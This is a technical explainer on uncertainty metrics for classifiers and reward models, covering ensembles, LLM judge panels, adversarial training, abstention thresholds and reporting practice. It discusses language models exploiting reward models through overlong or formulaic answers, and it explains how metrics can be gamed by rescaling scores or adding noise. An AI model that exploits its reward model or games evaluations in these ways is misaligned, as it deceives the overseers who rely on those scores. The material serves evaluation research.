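Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles that also differed in their pretraining seed. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. On ordinary data, the largest models agreed with human preferences on 71.4% of pairs of summaries and 69.2% of pairs of chat answers, and these rates hardly varied from model to model. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of the same 16 answers,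 they made different choices more than half the time. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased their disagreement.

One way to combine the scores is to subtract their standard deviation from their mean, which penalises answers the members disagree about. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
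| Good | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Bad, fools one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Bad, fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The penalty ranks the good answer above one that a single model overrates, but it doesn't help when all the models overrate the same answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat models overused formulaic answer formats. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not prevent these errors.

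Engineers can also search for disagreement to find comparisons that people should label. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two language models against each other. One writes an answer, and the other writes an alternative meant to make the members of an ensemble disagree about which is better. In small experiments with a simulated human judge, the trained models produced more comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and its average preference was wrong. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that members may also agree on a wrong preference, and a search for disagreement would tend to miss these cases.

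Afrin and Shihab show exactly how averaging and disagreement divide the error between them. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, and no judge is systematically more generous than the others. Then

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)}_{\text{variance of the average error}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)}_{\text{expected disagreement}} = \sigma^2$$

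With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the average keeps 62.5% of a single judge's error variance, and the other 37.5% appears as disagreement. As the correlation approaches 1, disagreement falls to zero and the average becomes no better than one judge. The average is as accurate as the average of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges, which is 1.6 in this example.

Using real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they used another model's scores as the measure of true quality. When that model scores an answer too low, all four judges appear to overrate it, so the model's mistake looks like an error the judges share. Comparing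 the judges with two independent measures of quality would remove this effect, but independent measures are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

Ensembles still gave a small benefit. On maths problems whose answers a program could check, a panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

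### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether using models from different companies avoids shared errors. It used nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models voted on 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. In two datasets, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it was to choose the better of two explanations.

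| | Sentences, first set | Sentences, second set | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Equivalent number of independent judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

In the first dataset, the first five judges together were worth 1.96 independent judges on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Methods that gave more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

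Some of the correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone, and Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagreed. The expected accuracies in the table already allow for this by treating items with low, medium and high human disagreement separately. On the first dataset, using these three levels explained 6.8% of the gap, and using ten explained 13.5%. Items with the same level of human disagreement can still differ in how hard they are for language models, so this adjustment may miss part of the effect.

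All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset. For independent judges, the expected number is less than one. The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 and wrong on 29.

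## How the three metrics trade off against each other

A classifier can do well on one metric for a bad reason, which another metric will often reveal. The table describes five invented classifiers for two equally common labels. All of them abstain when their confidence is below 80%, and both error columns count only errors made with at least 80% confidence.

| Classifier | Average confidence | Adversarial error | Resampled error |
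|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsure | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Calibrated but easily attacked | 95% | 100% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Wrong in ways peculiar to each draw | 95% | 100% | 1% |
| Wrong in ways common to all draws | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Cautious away from its data | 93% | 4% | 3% |

A classifier that is always unsure makes no confident errors. Of the three metrics, only average confidence shows that it never gives a confident answer, as it did for the Laplace approximation on the two spheres.

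The easily attacked classifier works well on unaltered inputs, but its confidence doesn't fall when altered inputs cause errors. CLIP, which labels images by comparing them with short text descriptions, has this weakness. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 1/255 and found that CLIP could be less uncertain about the altered photographs than about the originals.

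Calibration and adversarial error don't determine whether such failures persist in a new draw. For example, the next two classifiers have the same calibration and adversarial error, but one has a high resampled error and the other a low one. On the spheres, the bootstrap ensemble was close to the classifier whose draws share their failures.

The last classifier is slightly less confident on ordinary inputs and abstains on most altered ones. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining: ambiguity, when an input could have several labels, and novelty, when the classifier had little or no training data like it. Abstaining on novel inputs stops an adversary only if the classifier treats a slightly altered photograph as novel, which ordinary training does not teach it to do.

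### Passing all three tests and still failing

Suppose the people who labelled a set of street photographs called every moped a bicycle. A classifier trained on these labels calls mopeds bicycles with 99% confidence. Small changes to the pixels don't affect this answer, and retraining on the same labels reproduces it. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so the answer counts as right under all three metrics, and a classifier that recognised mopeds would score worse.

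*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes mislabelled inputs from ambiguous ones, which have several possible labels, and invalid ones, which have none. Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous inputs. From 10,000 handwritten digits, Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 on which a classifier's prediction had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. They then generated ambiguous images and tested 16 methods for flagging doubtful predictions. The methods that were best at detecting ambiguity did worse on adversarial images, and vice versa, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

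A classifier can also fail on inputs outside the allowed set. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019) notes that adversarial training protects poorly against changes that are larger than those used in training or of a different kind. In *Exploring Tradeoffs Between Safety Metrics with MNIST*, a small project with handwritten digits, for example, networks with adversarial training were the most accurate under attack but did worse than an ordinary network on digits distorted by effects such as fog and noise. This is weak evidence because the project used the same simple attacks for training and testing, as its author acknowledges.

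### The price of a higher threshold

Raising the abstention threshold removes confident errors under attack, but it also withholds right answers on ordinary inputs. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* measured this trade for a network that reads house numbers. Its training taught it to become less confident as an attack changed an image more, until at the limit it gave every label the same probability. These are four points on the resulting curve:

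| Right answers kept on ordinary images | Error under attack | Fall in error per point of right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no threshold) | 97.8% | – |
| 99% | 39.1% | 58.7 points |
| 98% | 37.6% | 1.5 points |
| 95% | 36.5% | 0.4 points |

The curve drops steeply and then almost levels off. Most of the successful attacks had lower confidence than nearly all right answers, so a low threshold removes them while losing few right answers. The remaining attacks had higher confidence than the least confident 5% of right answers, so removing them would mean losing many more right answers.

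The first column covers only the ordinary images that the network gets right, so it differs slightly from coverage, which also includes the ones it gets wrong. If a network has 97% accuracy, keeping 99% of its right answers gives a coverage between 96% and 99%, depending on how many wrong answers the threshold removes.

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the post office uses this network, and a misdirected letter again costs five times as much as having a clerk read one. Abstaining then saves the cost of four readings when the network would have been wrong, and adds the cost of one when it would have been right. If we ignore the ordinary mistakes that the threshold also catches, going from no threshold to 99% is worthwhile when more than about 0.4% of letters are attacks. Going from 99% to 98% is worthwhile only above 14%, and going from there to 95% only above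 41%.

Other networks have to give up much more coverage. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training methods by how well the trained networks abstain. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, networks trained with three strong methods could answer on only 18% to 26% of the images while keeping the error rate among their answers at 5%. One of these networks, trained with IKL-AT, classified 55.4% of the attacked images correctly. If its right answers had all ranked above its wrong ones, it could have answered on $0.554/0.95 \approx 58\%$ of the images at that error rate, but it answered on only 23%.

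### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two arguments that it is at least partly unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that predict the label well but that small changes can disrupt.

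A simple example shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, except that it has the wrong sign 5% of the time. A hundred other features average 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The mean of these hundred features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can move every feature by 0.6 can reverse the mean's sign and make this classifier wrong almost every time. The strong feature keeps its sign under the same attack, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, which is about five points less accurate than the first classifier when there is no attack.

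The conflict need not occur in every task. If every cat picture is more than twice the adversary's limit away from every dog picture, a classifier can label each altered picture by its nearest original and be right every time. The difficulty is then learning such a classifier from limited data. Some methods therefore train on additional unlabelled images, which has reduced the loss of accuracy. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes another objection, by Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish attacks that stay within the range of natural images from attacks that leave it. A classifier can change its answers outside that range without changing its answer on any natural image.

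Allowing low confidence can also remove the loss of accuracy, as *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* proves for a problem with two inputs. Suppose a cat is at 0 on a line and a dog is at 1, the two are equally common, and the adversary can move either by up to 1. The adversary can then turn each into an exact copy of the other. A classifier trained to label altered inputs correctly can do no better than give both positions the same label, so it is wrong on half of the unaltered animals.

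Now suppose the training target for an input moved by the full distance is 50% for each label. Half of the training examples at 0 are real cats, with a target of 100% "cat", and half are altered dogs, with a target of 50%. The best prediction at 0 is therefore 75% "cat", and the best at 1 is 75% "dog". The classifier labels every unaltered animal correctly, but with lower confidence. It resists the attack no better, because an altered dog at 0 looks exactly like a cat and no threshold can separate them.

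In practice, robust networks are still usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with counterparts trained without adversarial training, and only two of the robust networks were more accurate, by 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points. The first comparison used a similar but not identical architecture. For the second, on ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones. Among the robust CIFAR-10 networks tested at the 8/255 limit, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the best ordinary network but was still 4.27 points less accurate.

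Robust training can also make confidence less useful on ordinary images. The table shows some of Sournac and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs, with the AUGRC multiplied by 100. The AUGRC averages confident errors over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, ordinary | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
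| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 3.83 | 12.82 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.20 | 10.70 |

IKL-AT is almost exactly as accurate on ordinary images as standard adversarial training, but its AUGRC there is a quarter higher, so it is worse at giving its mistakes low confidence. The same pattern held on average across four schemes that Sournac and colleagues used to crop and distort the training images. The mean AUGRC rose from 3.17 to 4.16 on ordinary images and fell from 12.53 to 11.83 on attacked ones.

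EV-AT, the paper's own method, penalises the network when an attack changes the amount of evidence it finds for each label. It beat standard adversarial training on all four measures, so the trade-off among the older methods is not a fixed limit. But 88.2% is still well below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of similar design. Part of the gain comes from an existing technique that perturbs the network's weights during training. In a test with one of the image schemes, removing that technique raised the average AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 of standard adversarial training. AutoAttack searches for wrong labels regardless of confidence, so an attack that targets confident errors might give worse results for all the methods.

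Lu and colleagues also report preserving CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images while improving its calibration under attack. So there is no general proof that robustness must reduce accuracy, but anyone adopting a robust network should expect some loss of accuracy until a comparison with an ordinary network shows otherwise.

### Metrics as training targets

Engineers can improve each metric without making the classifier's uncertainty any better. Average confidence is the easiest to improve, because multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings confidence on almost every input close to 100% without changing any predicted label.

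Confident adversarial error has the opposite weakness. If the threshold stays at 80%, dividing all the scores by a large number eliminates confident errors, because every confidence falls below the threshold and the classifier stops answering. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the coverage and letting the threshold vary. With two labels, dividing the scores doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the classifier still answers the same inputs.

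Adversarial error without abstention is harder to improve cheaply, but it can still pull training towards an uninformative classifier. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the prediction under attack:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\hat x \in S(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full set of predicted probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10. A classifier that gives the same probabilities for every input has a penalty of zero, so only the ordinary loss prevents training from producing one. Engineers can also lower the measured error by making attacks fail, as happened with some randomised classifiers.

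Training the house-number network for low confidence under attack made its uncertainty more informative against these attacks, since most altered images now ranked below most ordinary ones in confidence. The network would still be near the bottom of a robust accuracy leaderboard, because robust accuracy doesn't account for abstention.

Resampled error can improve when a classifier gets worse. In the earlier example, five of the 10,000 inputs fool every ensemble. Suppose the attacker picks one of the first ensemble's failures at random.

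| Chance failures per ensemble | Shared failures | Ordinary error | Resampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.15% | 33% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.05% | 4.4% |

The extra failures hide the five shared ones. Engineers training for low resampled error could get the second row's results by adding noise, without correcting any of the failures that every ensemble shares. They should therefore require that adversarial error and ordinary error do not rise, and attack several ensembles at once to look for shared failures.

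### Choosing a metric for a use

When attackers can keep trying inputs on a fixed model, confident adversarial error at the threshold in use matters most, because an input that fools the model once will fool it every time. A low resampled error means only that those inputs might fail after retraining, which does not protect the model while it stays fixed.

If the classifier draws new weights or masks at each query, attackers can't prepare an input for the exact draw they will face, so the relevant error is the error on the worst fixed input. Resampled error gives a lower bound on it. Attackers can still submit the same input repeatedly. An input that succeeds on 7% of draws has a $1-0.93^{10} \approx 52\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the classifier kept a single hidden draw instead, that chance would be only 7%, because every attempt would give the same result.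 With new draws, keeping the chance below 1% over ten attempts requires an error per draw of at most about 0.1%.

Training a language model against a reward model is another case of repeated attempts on a fixed target, so adversarial error measures how much the language model could exploit. Resampled error measures how much of the gain would remain under a new reward model, which matters if engineers replace the reward model during training or use a second one to check the results. The new reward model should have different pretraining.

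In ordinary use, where nobody is searching for mistakes, selective risk on held-out data is more informative than adversarial error. Average confidence and calibration show whether users can take the stated probabilities literally. The held-out sample must be large enough, by the $3/n$ rule, to support the claimed error rate, and it must come from the conditions in which people will use the classifier.

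### Training runs and attack steps

Average confidence takes very little compute because it needs only one prediction per test image. The other metrics require gradients, which also account for most of the compute in training, so training runs are a convenient unit for comparison. If an ordinary run goes through 50,000 images 100 times, it takes 5 million gradient computations. An attack on 10,000 test images with 100 steps and 10 restarts takes 10 million, or as many as two training runs.

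| Measurement | Extra training | Attack | Total, in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| Adversarial error, one network | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial error, ensemble of five | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Resampled error, ensemble of five | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Resampled error, dropout with 10 draws per step | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Resampled error, ensemble of five with adversarial training | 55 | 10 | 65 |

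For an ordinary ensemble, retraining takes less compute than the attack. With adversarial training, retraining takes more. According to *SORA*, TRADES takes ten attack steps for each training update, so each training run needs about eleven times as much compute. Drawing new masks for a dropout network takes no extra compute, but attacking it takes more than attacking five separate networks because the attack averages ten gradients at every step.

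A thorough attack can take much more computation than these examples. The evaluation in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* used 84 restarts and compared 200 steps with 1,000. Even at 200 steps, 84 restarts take 16,800 gradient computations per image, so attacking 10,000 images takes as much computation as about 34 training runs. Testing only 1,000 images cuts this to about 3.4 training runs, but it makes the interval for the error rate about three times as wide and doesn't reduce the computation needed for retraining.

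### What to report

An error rate under attack means little without the conditions that produced it. A report on the three metrics should give the following details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Its value, the score it applies to, and the separate data used to choose it |
| Coverage | The share of ordinary inputs answered, with the accuracy and average confidence on all of them |
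| Allowed set | The distance measure and limit, with results for several limits |
| Attack budget | Steps, step size, restarts, draws per step and the loss maximised, with checks that the attack is strong enough |
| Level of redrawing | What changed between ensembles: masks, weights, training seed, data or pretraining |
| Number of draws | The members of each ensemble and the number of independent pairs of ensembles |
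| Intervals | The range for each error rate, covering variation between training runs as well as between images |

Developers should report coverage and both error rates at the same threshold. Otherwise, they could report coverage at a low threshold and confident errors at a high one. They should also state whether the resampled error rate covers all test inputs or only those that fooled the first ensemble.

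Sournac and colleagues followed much of this practice. They held the architecture and training budget constant, trained every network three times, and tested limits from 0 to 8/255. One result shows why the last item in the table matters. With one scheme for distorting the training images, TRADES averaged 47.7% accuracy under attack, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 7.8 points.

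If the only uncertainty came from sampling 10,000 images, the 95% interval would be about 1 point either side of 47.7%. An interval based on the three runs is far wider:

$$4.30 \times \frac{7.8}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 19 \text{ points either side}$$

The factor of 4.30 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from only three runs. The same calculation works for resampled error if each pair of ensembles gives one number and no two pairs share an ensemble. Testing five new ensembles on the failures of a single old one would leave out how much the result varies with the choice of old ensemble.
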